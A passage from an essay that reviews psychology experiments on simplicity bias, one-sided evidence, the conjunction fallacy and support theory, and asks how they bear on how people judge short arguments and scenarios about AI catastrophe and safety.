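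Further experiments reduced the error by giving people a reason to consider the absences. In one, exactly four ounces of oil are missing from a storeroom. Machine A takes four ounces, and machines B and C take two each. Anyone who concludes that machine A was refilled has to consider whether B and C were too, because refilling all three would have used eight ounces.

Short arguments about AI also depend on certain things not happening. The catastrophe argument holds only if nobody manages to correct the AI or shut it down, and the safety argument holds only if no early mistake is too large to survive. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo told people what was absent and many still neglected it, while someone who hears a two-sentence argument isn't told what must be absent.

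### When people prefer complexity

Outside these invented cases, people often prefer complex explanations. Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues collected real explanations, many from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and had people rate them. Explanations rated as more complex also got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.49. The researchers had expected complexity to count against an explanation, as quoted in Improbable Research's *People's preferences for complex explanations (new study)* (2017).

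This doesn't show that people like extra causes for their own sake. An explanation on Reddit may seem complex because its writer knows more or answers more of the question, and a correlation can't separate these reasons. In Treda's case, one disease already explains both symptoms, so a second adds nothing. The two findings are compatible if people accept more complexity when it explains more.

Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, propose that people treat simplicity as a sign that an explanation was probable to begin with, and complexity as a sign that it fits the facts. They asked participants to compare elves that had one disease that can cause two symptoms with elves that had two diseases that can each cause one symptom. Answers ran from −5 for one disease to 5 for two. Participants asked which kind of elf they would be more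 likely to pick at random averaged −2.2, and those asked which kind was more likely to develop both symptoms averaged 1.4.

If that is right, people should favour simple explanations less when causes are unreliable, because they then also have to judge how well each explanation fits the evidence. Johnson and colleagues found this too. People favoured the simple explanation by 3.8 points when diseases always caused their symptoms, but by about 2.5 points when the separate diseases caused their symptoms only 70% or 80% of the time.

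People also favoured the simple explanation more strongly for physical systems, such as ultraviolet waves, than for social ones, such as volleyball teams. In the final experiment, people on average still preferred the simple explanation in every case, from 2.8 points for reliable physical causes down to 1.2 for unreliable social ones. A future with advanced AI would involve governments and companies as well as machines, and few of its causes would be reliable, so people's preference for simple explanations of it is probably weaker than the results for alien diseases suggest.

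Part of this theory is in dispute. When Vrantsidis and Lombrozo used very similar scenarios, people thought the simpler explanation fitted the facts better, the opposite of what Johnson and colleagues found. In the supplement to *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, they call the difference unexpected and investigate whether small changes in wording produced it. Because wording might reverse this preference, it is a weak basis for predicting how people will judge arguments about AI.

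Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, offer another way to reconcile the results, proposing that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. They report support for this in four studies, in which some participants predicted how complex a satisfying explanation would be and others wrote or rated explanations. On this view, a two-sentence argument should seem adequate to someone who thinks of human extinction as a single event, but not to someone who thinks of it as the end of a long, complicated process. Likewise, "engineers will fix it" should seem adequate only to listeners who expect the fix to be simple.

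### Simple, or easy to follow?

A recent preprint, *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations*, offers a different account of the disease experiments. Lombrozo interpreted the results to mean that people give simple explanations a higher probability before they consider the evidence. But the preprint reports that people made mathematical mistakes when estimating those starting probabilities, and that these mistakes favoured the complex explanation.

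People sometimes favoured the simple explanation too much when they judged probabilities after learning the symptoms. But this bias vanished when the researchers described the complex explanation more accessibly, or when participants had seen several similar problems. The number of causes stayed the same, so the preprint suggests that people had been responding to how easy each explanation was to process.

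This considerably weakens Lombrozo's interpretation, but not her observation that people chose the single disease too often. Her fourth experiment fits the new account, since telling students how many aliens had both diseases saved them a multiplication. An older study by David Lagnado, which she describes, fits it too. In that study, 20 computer science graduates each saw several versions of such a problem, and none preferred the simple explanation when it was less probable. The new account less easily explains why people chose three causes over two when a single disease lay behind the three, unless a common cause makes a story easier to follow.

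The two interpretations make different predictions about the AI debate. If the number of assumptions matters, an argument with six independent premises should always be at a disadvantage against one with three. If ease matters, a good writer could remove that disadvantage without removing a premise. Practice should also reduce it, so someone who has read twenty arguments about AI should be less attracted to the simplest of them than someone reading their first. An experiment could distinguish between the interpretations by varying how easy an argument is to read while keeping the number of premises the same.

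*The Allure of Simplicity*, a preprint describing experiments with 1,312 people, reports that labelling an explanation "simplest" could bias people's choices beyond what the probabilities justified. Labels such as "most complex" and "most unifying" had no such consistent effect. People were less swayed by "simplest" when the explanations were more familiar and less mathematical. Calling an argument for danger or for safety "the simple case" may therefore make it more persuasive, particularly to listeners who are new to the subject.

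### Hearing one side

In the experiments so far, participants had all the relevant facts, even if they used them badly. The suspicion about AI risk arguments is that they convince people because facts are missing. Kahneman uses the phrase "what you see is all there is" for the habit of making little allowance for missing facts.

Kahneman and Amos Tversky had already linked confidence to consistency in 1973. If they were right, people could be most confident when least accurate. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) tested the idea in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, using legal disputes in which participants knew they had heard only one side.

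Their first experiment used two civil cases, two criminal cases and two child custody disputes. In one of the civil cases, a union representative named Thornton sues a drugstore for false arrest. The manager had told him to stop interviewing employees on the shop floor. The union contract allowed this restriction, but nobody had enforced it before. Thornton refused, and the manager had him arrested. Thornton's side argues that the store was harassing him, and the store argues that it was within its rights.

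The 137 students read the background to each case. Some then read the arguments for both sides and voted. The others read one side's arguments or none, and the instructions repeatedly reminded them that the jurors had seen both sides. The arguments contained no facts beyond those in the background, so the missing arguments were fairly easy to imagine. Everyone predicted how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff, and gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number.

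| | Plaintiff's side only | Defendant's side only | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction, votes out of 20 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| Average width of the 90% range, in votes | 10.5 | 10.3 | 11.1 |
| Average error, percentage points | 22 | 18 | 18 |

The students leaned towards whichever side they had read, and the two groups differed by 2.8 votes. They leaned most when independent readers found both sides persuasive and about equally strong.

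The difference in confidence was small. One-sided readers gave ranges averaging 10.4 votes, and two-sided readers gave ranges averaging 11.1, about 7% wider. But the one-sided readers' ranges should have been wider, because those readers had to allow for how jurors would react to arguments the readers hadn't seen. One-sided readers also became more confident as they went through the cases, while two-sided readers became less confident.

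Students who read only the plaintiff's side made larger errors than students who read both sides, but students who read only the defendant's side were just as accurate as those who read both.

A later experiment made the arguments longer and more lifelike. Brenner and colleagues showed 203 students videos of actors arguing two of the cases for nearly four minutes each. Predictions averaged 12.6 votes after the plaintiff's lawyer and 7.7 after the defendant's, a gap of 4.9 votes that was much larger than in the earlier experiment. The excess confidence was again only about 0.7 votes.

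In the last experiment, a single question was enough to reduce the lean. The 149 students read one side of each of two cases, and half of them were asked, before making their predictions, whether the other side's arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The predictions of students who had read opposite sides differed by 7.1 votes without the question and by 2.7 with it. Students who answered the question expected the other side's arguments to be only slightly weaker. They seem to have had a reasonable opinion of the other side all along but not to have used it until asked.

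### Half the arguments

Students in the legal experiments knew they were missing something. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, studied people who had no such warning. Their 1,261 online participants read about a school that was running out of water and could either merge with another school or stay separate. One group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. The others read the neutral point and only one side's three arguments.

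People who read about half the information were as likely as those who read both sides to think they had enough, and they rated themselves equally competent to decide. The arguments they read strongly affected their recommendations. Merging was recommended by about 88% of people who read only the arguments for it, 55% of those who read both sides, and about 23% of those who read only the arguments against it.

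One-sided readers were also more confident that they had chosen well, averaging 71 out of 100, compared with 65 for people who had read both sides. Some of the one-sided readers then read the arguments they had missed. Their confidence fell from 71 to 67, and about two thirds of them kept their original recommendation. Unlike the jury predictions, the school's decision had no correct answer, so the experiment could not test whether one-sided readers were less accurate.

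Neither experiment isolates the effect of having few facts. People who read one side of the school's dilemma had fewer arguments than the other group, and their arguments all supported the same side. Either difference could have made them more confident. In the legal cases, every group had the same facts, but the groups differed in whether the students encountered an argument that conflicted with the first.

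Other research suggests that the effect of extra information on confidence depends on whether it conflicts with what people already have. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* describes a study in which Stuart Oskamp gave clinicians information about a patient in stages. Their confidence rose a great deal with each stage, while their accuracy improved only a little. This seems to contradict the legal experiments, but Brenner and colleagues explain that Oskamp's additional information mostly agreed with what the clinicians already had. They also cite work by Peterson and Pitz, who asked people to predict how many games baseball teams would win in a season. Conflicting information, such as good pitching and poor hitting, usually led people to give wider ranges.

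These studies support the part of Kahneman's account about coherence. They don't show that having few facts makes people confident, except by leaving less to conflict. A direct test would give some people two arguments and others six, with all the arguments in agreement. If having few facts is itself convincing, the people with two should be surer, but Oskamp's results suggest they would be less sure. In that case, an argument about AI with many supporting details might be more convincing than a bare one, as long as nothing in it conflicts.

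### What carries over to AI

Of these findings, the tendency to favour the side one has heard probably applies best to AI risk arguments. Brenner and colleagues found it when students who knew exactly what information they lacked predicted events they couldn't observe. Many people first hear about AI risk from one speaker arguing for one conclusion, and they should be at least as susceptible. The tendency may be weaker among people who have followed the debate, since they can recall the other side's arguments unprompted. Asking listeners how strong the other side's reply would be, before asking them for a probability, is an easy remedy to try with arguments for both danger and safety.

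That question can help only with arguments that exist. The experimenters withheld information they could have supplied, and they later gave it to some readers of the school's dilemma. Someone who hears only the case for catastrophe is likewise missing arguments that LeCun or Pinker could supply. But nobody can supply observations of an AI that surpasses people at everything, so people who hear both sides could still be too confident if both speakers rely on guesses about such an AI.

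The disease experiments are less like the AI debate. Their participants knew every possible cause, and in most versions they also knew how common each one was. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, a study of apps that assess medical symptoms, notes that psychologists use alien illnesses to keep people from relying on prior knowledge, and it advises caution about such results. People who think about AI have no list of possible causes, and they already have opinions about technology, companies and governments.

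Explaining something that has happened also differs from forecasting something that may not. Treda certainly has the symptoms, so the probabilities of the possible explanations add up to 100%, and making one less probable makes the others more probable. A catastrophe may never happen, and each separate route to it adds to the total risk. Suppose a listener thinks that AI seizing power alone has a 4% chance and that AI seizing power during a war has a 2% chance, with no overlap. A preference for the simpler story might change these to 5% and 1%. The listener would then be wrong about how a catastrophe would come about, but the total would still be 6%. A preference for simple explanations therefore does not by itself show that people overestimate or underestimate the danger. Researchers would have to ask participants for the total probability to find out.

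Lombrozo's fourth experiment gives some reason to expect a stronger effect in the AI debate, because people relied on simplicity less once they had a clear probability, and nobody has one for AI catastrophe. Johnson and colleagues mention geopolitical forecasts as a case where people may have little relevant information about probabilities. They think simplicity is often a sensible guide in such cases, though not when a more complex explanation fits the facts better. Nobody can check whether people rely on simplicity too much when they judge AI risk, as anyone could in the experiment about aliens by multiplying two fractions.

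## How scenario detail changes probability judgments

Most arguments about AI risk are forecasts, and many forecasters present theirs as scenarios. Adding an event to a scenario can't make it more probable, but people often rate the longer version as more probable, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested professional forecasters for this error. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them analysts from industry, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that, in 1983, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. Everyone chose from nine options, ranging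 from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

The forecasters who read about Poland gave an average probability of 0.47%, and those who didn't gave 0.14%. (These are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few high estimates.) The first figure should not have been higher, because any future with both an invasion and a break in relations also has a break in relations. Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern with another question for forecasters and with one for students.

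| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations (forecasters) | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls 30% (forecasters) | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood drowns more than 1,000 people (students) | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The groups were more inconsistent than the gaps in the table suggest. Suppose half of all possible breaks in relations would follow an invasion of Poland. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.47% to the invasion and the break together should then assign 0.94% to a break from any cause, nearly seven times what the other forecasters assigned.

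However, the experiment doesn't show which group was wrong. Forecasters who read only about the break may not have thought of Poland, in which case their 0.14% was too low and the scenario reminded the others of a real danger. Or the scenario may have led its readers to estimate too high. Neither event happened in 1983, but we would expect that under either estimate. The same uncertainty applies to someone who raises their estimate of AI catastrophe after reading a scenario. They may have been persuaded more than they should have been, or they may have learned of a route to catastrophe they had overlooked.

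### Which details persuade

Not every added detail has this effect. Tversky and Kahneman told students that a health survey had selected a man, Mr. F., at random. They asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Of 115 students, 58% chose the longer statement. Only 29% chose it when the man over 55 was instead an unrelated Mr. G., whose age, unlike Mr. F.'s own, does not help to explain Mr. F.'s heart attack.

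Adding a motive can also make an act seem more likely. Students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. One group's list included "killed one of his employees", and 23% of that group ranked it above drug addiction. Another group's list added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, and 50% of that group ranked it above drug addiction. Tversky and Kahneman report that a motive tends to raise the judged probability of an act if it explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself, and doesn't come to mind unprompted. They suspect that the oil question had a smaller effect than the Polish one because people who imagine a large fall in oil use already think of rising prices.

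A scenario's author can make it more convincing by supplying causes that readers wouldn't have thought of. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a lawyer who fills in unknown facts with guesses about the motive or the method, which makes the case more coherent but less probable. This is easier when fewer facts are known, because there are more gaps to fill and a guess is less likely to conflict with a known fact. A lack of evidence could therefore make a story more persuasive, although none of these experiments varied how many facts were known.

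### How much is due to wording?

The best-known version of the fallacy is about a fictional woman named Linda, who is 31, outspoken, and deeply concerned with discrimination and social justice. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second option.

Critics have objected that the students may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist" because it appeared next to "bank teller and feminist", in which case they made no mistake. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by changing the shorter option to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist. The error became less common, but 57% of students still made it. Tversky and Kahneman also gave doctors lists of symptoms and found that, on average, 91% judged a likely and an unlikely symptom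 together more probable than the unlikely one alone. Sixty of the 62 doctors they asked afterwards said they had not assumed that a symptom listed alone was the patient's only one.

The effect also appears when the question doesn't use the word "probable". In another experiment, students could win $25 by picking a sequence of colours that then appeared in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Among students playing for real money, 65% preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can never win when the shorter one loses. But it has a larger share of green, so it looks more like what such a die would produce.

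Another objection is that people reason badly about probabilities but well about counts. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* reviews a 1996 dispute in which the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many supposed biases disappear when researchers ask about frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found a large effect of this kind in 1983. They asked students how many men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and how many were both over 55 and had had one.

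| How the students answered | Share who gave the combination a higher figure |
|---|---|
| As percentages | 65% |
| As percentages, after also estimating the share over 55 | 31% |
| As numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| As numbers out of 100 men, after also estimating the number over 55 | 11% |

These changes make the error much less common, but all of these students saw both questions and could compare them. Counts helped much less when different people answered each question. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and another group how many seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, yet the median answer was 13.4 for the "ing" words and only 4.7 for the broader group.

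The objection doesn't explain the inconsistency between people who see different descriptions. Like the forecasters in Istanbul, most readers of an AI scenario read the story without also judging its ending separately. A researcher could ask them to imagine 100 possible futures and say how many end in catastrophe, and then how many of those follow the story. Readers would then more easily notice if their second number was larger than their first.

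### Support theory

Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) offers a general explanation. It proposes that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997) states the theory's two steps as equations.

To begin with, each description has some amount of support, written s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. Support may come from statistics, or just from how easily examples come to mind. The judged probability of A, when the only alternative is B, is A's share of the total:

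judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The next step concerns what happens when someone "unpacks" a description into specific possibilities. If a general description H covers two separate possibilities, H₁ and H₂, then

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂)

For example, "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" should have at least as much support as "homicide", although both describe the same event. The longer phrase may remind people of cases they had forgotten or draw attention to cases they were neglecting. If people judge the two kinds of homicide separately, the combined support should be at least as high as for the longer phrase.

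Unpacking a claim therefore raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it. The invented numbers below illustrate how far a speaker could shift that probability in either direction without offering new evidence.

| Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Judged probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| One general phrase, support 1 | One general phrase, support 9 | 10% |
| Three specific routes, support 2 | One general phrase, support 9 | 18% |
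| One general phrase, support 1 | Three specific reasons, support 14 | 7% |
| Three specific routes, support 2 | Three specific reasons, support 14 | 12.5% |

People unpack only one side when they describe three ways for AI to escape control and then say "or everything might be fine", or when they list three safeguards and dismiss the bad outcomes as "some kind of disaster".

Koehler and colleagues tested what happens when people judge several possibilities separately. They told 115 students and staff at Stanford that certain university students all majored in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. For each student they named one course the student had taken, and participants estimated the probability of one major. Only one of the four majors could be right, so the four estimates for a given course should have added up to 100%. Only seven of the 115 participants had totals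 of 100% or less. (Participants judged a different named student for each major, so they weren't contradicting themselves about any one person, but they had the same information about each.)

Support theory explains the excess by saying that people discount the possibilities they lump together as "some other major". If A is the major in question and B, C and D are the others, then

s(not A) = w × (s(B) + s(C) + s(D))

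where w is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose each major has a support of 5. With no discount, w is 1 and each major gets 5/(5 + 15), or 25%. If people give the other majors only half the support they would have separately, w is 0.5. Each major then gets 5/(5 + 7.5), or 40%, and the total is 160%.

Koehler and colleagues also found that the totals were higher when the course was typical of social science students, such as statistics, than when it was unusual for them, such as modern physics. A statistics course fits all four majors fairly well, so by itself it doesn't raise the total probability that the student has one of them, which was already 100%. They explain the increase by proposing that people discount the alternatives more heavily when the possibility in front of them has a lot of support:

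w = 1 − b × s(A)

If b is 0.05, the four judged probabilities add up to 108% when each major has a support of 2 and 143% when each has a support of 8.

Rapid AI progress fits stories in which AI seizes power, criminals misuse it, or it cures most diseases and nothing terrible follows. If people judge each story separately, news of rapid progress may make all of them seem more probable. A survey that asked only about AI seizing power would then record an increase, even if the news was no stronger evidence for that story than for the others.

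Support theory implies that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities add up to 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100% and extended the theory to allow for them.

Unpacking can also lower an estimate, which the theory's second step rules out. Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) asked people about deaths from disease, sometimes naming a few diseases and adding "or any other disease" so that the question still covered every disease. Naming typical causes of death, such as heart disease and cancer, didn't raise the estimates much, but naming less typical ones, such as pneumonia and cirrhosis, lowered them. People seem to have judged the whole category partly by the weak examples they were given.

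A scenario writer who picks a strange route to catastrophe might therefore make readers think catastrophe in general is less likely. Critics can get the same effect by always discussing the oddest version of the danger. Alarmed writers can likewise make safety seem less likely by discussing only the most naive plan for achieving it.

### What people forget when a list is incomplete

Scenarios and lists also affect what people leave out. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012; first published in 1978) used a diagram of reasons a car might not start. Its seven main branches included the battery, the ignition system, the fuel system and vandalism, and the last was "all other problems". Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and divided them among the branches. Another group of mechanics did the same after the researchers had removed three branches from the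 diagram.

A mechanic who noticed the gap should have moved all the missing cases to "all other problems". If the three missing branches accounted for 40 cars and "other" for 6, the shortened diagram should have had 46 under "other". The mechanics increased that category by only about half as much as they should have, and people who weren't mechanics did worse. They assigned the remaining cars to the branches still on the page, which made those branches seem more important than before.

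In the same study, adding detail to the diagram had only small effects, whether the detail was spread over the whole diagram or confined to some branches. But when one branch was split into two, people assigned more cars to the two combined than to the original. This suggests that listing a possibility separately affects judgments more than describing it at length.

*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors with shortened fault trees but still didn't allow fully for what was missing. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), Russo and Kolzow tested three possible reasons: people may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust that whoever drew the diagram listed everything important. They conclude that failing to think of causes is a broad threat to estimates of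 likelihood, and that being unsure where a cause belongs can add to it.

These experiments imply that a detailed scenario can make people overestimate the probability of the route to catastrophe it describes and underestimate the routes it leaves out. Readers of a story in which AI takes over by hacking could therefore put the total probability of catastrophe too high or too low. A company that publishes a list of dangers it has tested for may likewise make readers too confident that it has covered every danger, and even an expert cannot recall dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

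### Scenarios and forecasters

Experts on politics make similar errors when they work through scenarios. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which specialists considered possible futures for countries such as Canada, which then seemed at risk of losing Quebec. They estimated the probabilities of broad outcomes, then imagined in more detail how different versions of each could happen. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes then added up to well over one.

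At least some of those estimates must have been too high. If an expert gives 60%, 50% and 40% to three futures, only one of which can happen, dividing each by 1.5 gives 40%, 33% and 27%, which add up to 100%. That makes the estimates consistent, but it doesn't show which scenario the expert had rated too likely.

Tetlock also found that scenarios affected "foxes", his name for experts who draw on many ideas, more than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea. Foxes were the better forecasters overall, but the openness that usually helped them seems to have made it easier for them to find each new story plausible. People who take AI scenarios seriously may therefore be showing the same normally useful openness, while people who are unmoved may just be attached to a theory.

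Tetlock later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, a research team that entered a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency. Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014) report that the project randomly assigned volunteers to different kinds of training or to none, and that probability training improved accuracy more than scenario training did. Scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures and organise them in decision trees. Probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates.

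That result doesn't show that scenarios are harmful. The scenario training also warned people about probabilities that add up to more than 100%, so it was closer to correcting the problem than to just exposing people to vivid stories. The questions were also mostly about near-term events, such as whether a leader would leave office. Past frequencies are a good guide to many such events, but there are none for the arrival of superhuman AI.

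Companies and governments usually write scenarios to make planners less sure of a single forecast. Paul Schoemaker (1993) ran experiments with business students and found that working through several scenarios could widen the ranges they gave for uncertain quantities. People's ranges are usually too narrow, so this can be an improvement. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) studied experts judging long-term transport investments and did not find that multiple scenarios made them generally less confident. The experts' views of an investment depended on how useful it would be in the scenario they had just considered, and they came to prefer more flexible investments.

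The effect of scenarios probably depends on how many there are and how much they differ. A single scenario gives readers only one future to imagine. Several contrasting ones give them conflicting information, which made people less certain in the experiments on one-sided evidence. But readers of several scenarios could consider a wider range of futures and still overestimate the probability of each one.

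### Clues that favour nobody

A scenario usually mixes real evidence with details that have no bearing on whether its conclusion is true. The effect of these nondiagnostic details is hard to measure in ordinary stories, because a seemingly irrelevant detail may hint at something or make the author seem well informed. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by telling participants exactly how probable each kind of clue was.

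They recruited 379 people at the University of Siena. Some read about a series of thefts in a small town, committed by one of two suspects. These participants received ten clues, one at a time, and after each clue they used a slider to show how likely each suspect was to be the thief. They earned more money the closer they were to the truth. Each clue had a 45% chance of incriminating the real thief, a 30% chance of incriminating the other suspect, and a 25% chance of mentioning neither. These neutral clues were equally likely whoever was guilty, so their likelihood ratio was 1 and they should not have changed anyone's estimate.

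A clue against a suspect had a likelihood ratio of 45/30, or 1.5. Someone who started at 50% should therefore have moved to 60% after one such clue, 69% after two and 77% after three. If the next clue was neutral, they should have stayed at 77%.

Another group saw the same story and evidence, but whenever a neutral clue was due, they got a message that there was no new information. A third group had an equivalent problem about coloured balls drawn from one of two urns, with white balls in place of neutral clues. The table compares what the groups did after these uninformative events.

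| | Story with neutral clues | Story with "no new information" | Coloured balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often people changed their estimate | 76% | 62% | 64% |
| Average error, percentage points | 14 | 5 | 10 |
| People best described as updating sensibly on real clues but returning to 50% after uninformative events | 45% | 11% | 31% |

The neutral clues made people less certain without turning them against either suspect. People often went back to 50% even when they had strong evidence against one man. Albertazzi and colleagues used these results to simulate how many rounds a person would need to become 90% sure. The median was 41 with neutral clues in the story and 29 with messages instead.

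This seems to conflict with the result about Poland, where extra detail made a conclusion look more probable. But the invasion was a plausible cause of the breakdown in relations, whereas the neutral clues didn't implicate either man. Detail that supports no conclusion may therefore weaken a story's effect, while an invented cause strengthens it. The chemical trigger in "AI 2027" explains how an AI might kill people, so it is more like the invasion than like a neutral clue.

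The experiment's participants also began at about 50%, so going back to 50% could mean either that they treated the matter as a coin toss or that they forgot the evidence and returned to where they started. Someone might start at 5% for AI catastrophe and move to 20% after hearing some evidence. Irrelevant details should then lower their estimate towards 5% if the details make them forget the evidence, but raise it towards 50% if the details make them feel that anything could happen. An experiment in which one suspect starts out much more likely to be guilty could distinguish these explanations.

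### Unlikely stories with likelier endings

Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. Every step seems likely, but the probability of the whole scenario is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. A reader who finishes the ten-step story feeling 80% sure of it has probably judged how well each step follows from the one before. Tversky and Kahneman suggest something similar about the invasion of Poland. People more naturally ask how likely a break in relations would be after an invasion than how likely both events are, and their high answer to the first question may raise their answer to the second.

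A scenario's ending is usually more likely than the full scenario, because some of the steps are details that the ending doesn't need. Suppose that a ten-step scenario has an 11% chance of happening in full. Five of the steps are enough to bring about a catastrophe and have a 33% chance of all happening, while the other five specify the year, the country, the company, the weapon and the first target. The probability of catastrophe is then at least 33%. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of all ten steps has shown only that the author is unlikely to be right about every step.

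Other routes may also lead to the same ending. The probability of an outcome is

P(outcome) = P(scenario happens) + P(scenario doesn't happen) × P(outcome if it doesn't)

if the scenario always ends in that outcome. Suppose there is a 20% chance of catastrophe even if the ten-step scenario fails somewhere. The total is then 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.2, or about 29%. If there is no other route, the total is 11%. The ten steps can't tell us which of these is right, so a critic who wants to use the scenario's low probability against the broader claim has to argue that the other routes are improbable too.

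An event can be unsurprising even when the story behind it would have seemed absurd beforehand. Dawes describes a Western Airlines flight that landed on a closed runway in Mexico City in 1979 and hit a truck. The pilot and navigator had slept only four or five hours in the previous day. Smog hid the construction work, the radio failed two minutes before landing, and the control tower told the crew they were left of the track without saying that they were heading for the wrong runway. The controller then confused the two runways. If each of these five problems independently affected one flight in ten, all five would occur together on one flight in 100,000. A prediction of that exact sequence for that flight would have been hard to believe, even though it was safe to predict that some airliner would crash that year.

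Dawes argues that the story explains the crash but does little to help predict the next one, since tired crews, bad weather and radio trouble are all common on flights that land safely. A forecaster would have to compare how often flights with and without these problems crashed. No such records exist for AI catastrophe, so a scenario can show how one might happen but gives little idea of how often similar futures would end in one.

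People also tend to underestimate the probability of outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a careful plan, which succeeds only if a series of likely steps all work, and which any one of many unlikely mishaps could ruin. If a plan has ten steps and each is 95% likely to work given that the earlier ones did, the plan has about a 40% chance of failing. Yet each story about a particular failure seems far-fetched, while a story in which everything works is easy to make convincing.

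This effect favours whichever side of the AI debate predicts an outcome that needs everything to go right. If safety requires ten precautions to all work, readers are likely to be too easily persuaded by a smooth account of how engineers will manage, and critics who reject each possible failure as far-fetched will underestimate the danger. If catastrophe requires an AI to complete ten difficult steps, and people could stop it at any of them, readers are likely to overrate the story in which it succeeds.

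## What happens when people hear AI risk arguments

A few researchers have asked people how likely an AI catastrophe is, presented a case for expecting one, and then asked again. Kestin and Soares did this at a public lecture at Harvard University in March 2026 (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and coauthor of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presented the case in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments collected from colleagues. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

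Attendees estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both before and after the event. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (61%) stayed in the same range, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

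| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

None of the ten self-described experts moved up, but only two moved down, which could easily be chance.

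Average confidence rose from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and by 0.8 among people who had known only a little about the subject. People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs, not just becoming unsettled. But Kahneman's account predicts the same result, because people who have heard a coherent story should feel more confident whether or not the evidence is good.

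If simple arguments persuade more than they should, we would expect larger shifts in opinion among newcomers, who know fewer facts and objections that could conflict with what they hear. We would also expect this from ordinary learning, because an argument may give people a good reason to change their minds when they first hear it, but not when they hear it again after already considering it.

One result fits ordinary learning less well. Newcomers and people who already knew the arguments gave about the same estimates before the event, but newcomers gave higher ones afterwards. If the newcomers had only been catching up, they should have started lower. The experienced people may have heard more objections, and the newcomers' estimates may fall once they hear those objections too. This is weak evidence of overreaction, because the least familiar group of meaningful size had only 15 people.

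The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of spending an hour among sympathetic people and answering the same question twice. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Their median estimate was already about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the paper.

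The paper reports a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the rise in estimates. This measures how strong the evidence is that the audience tended to raise its estimates, not how strongly the talk supports its conclusion. Someone who moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range treated the whole event as evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about 2.3.

### Brief arguments, with and without replies

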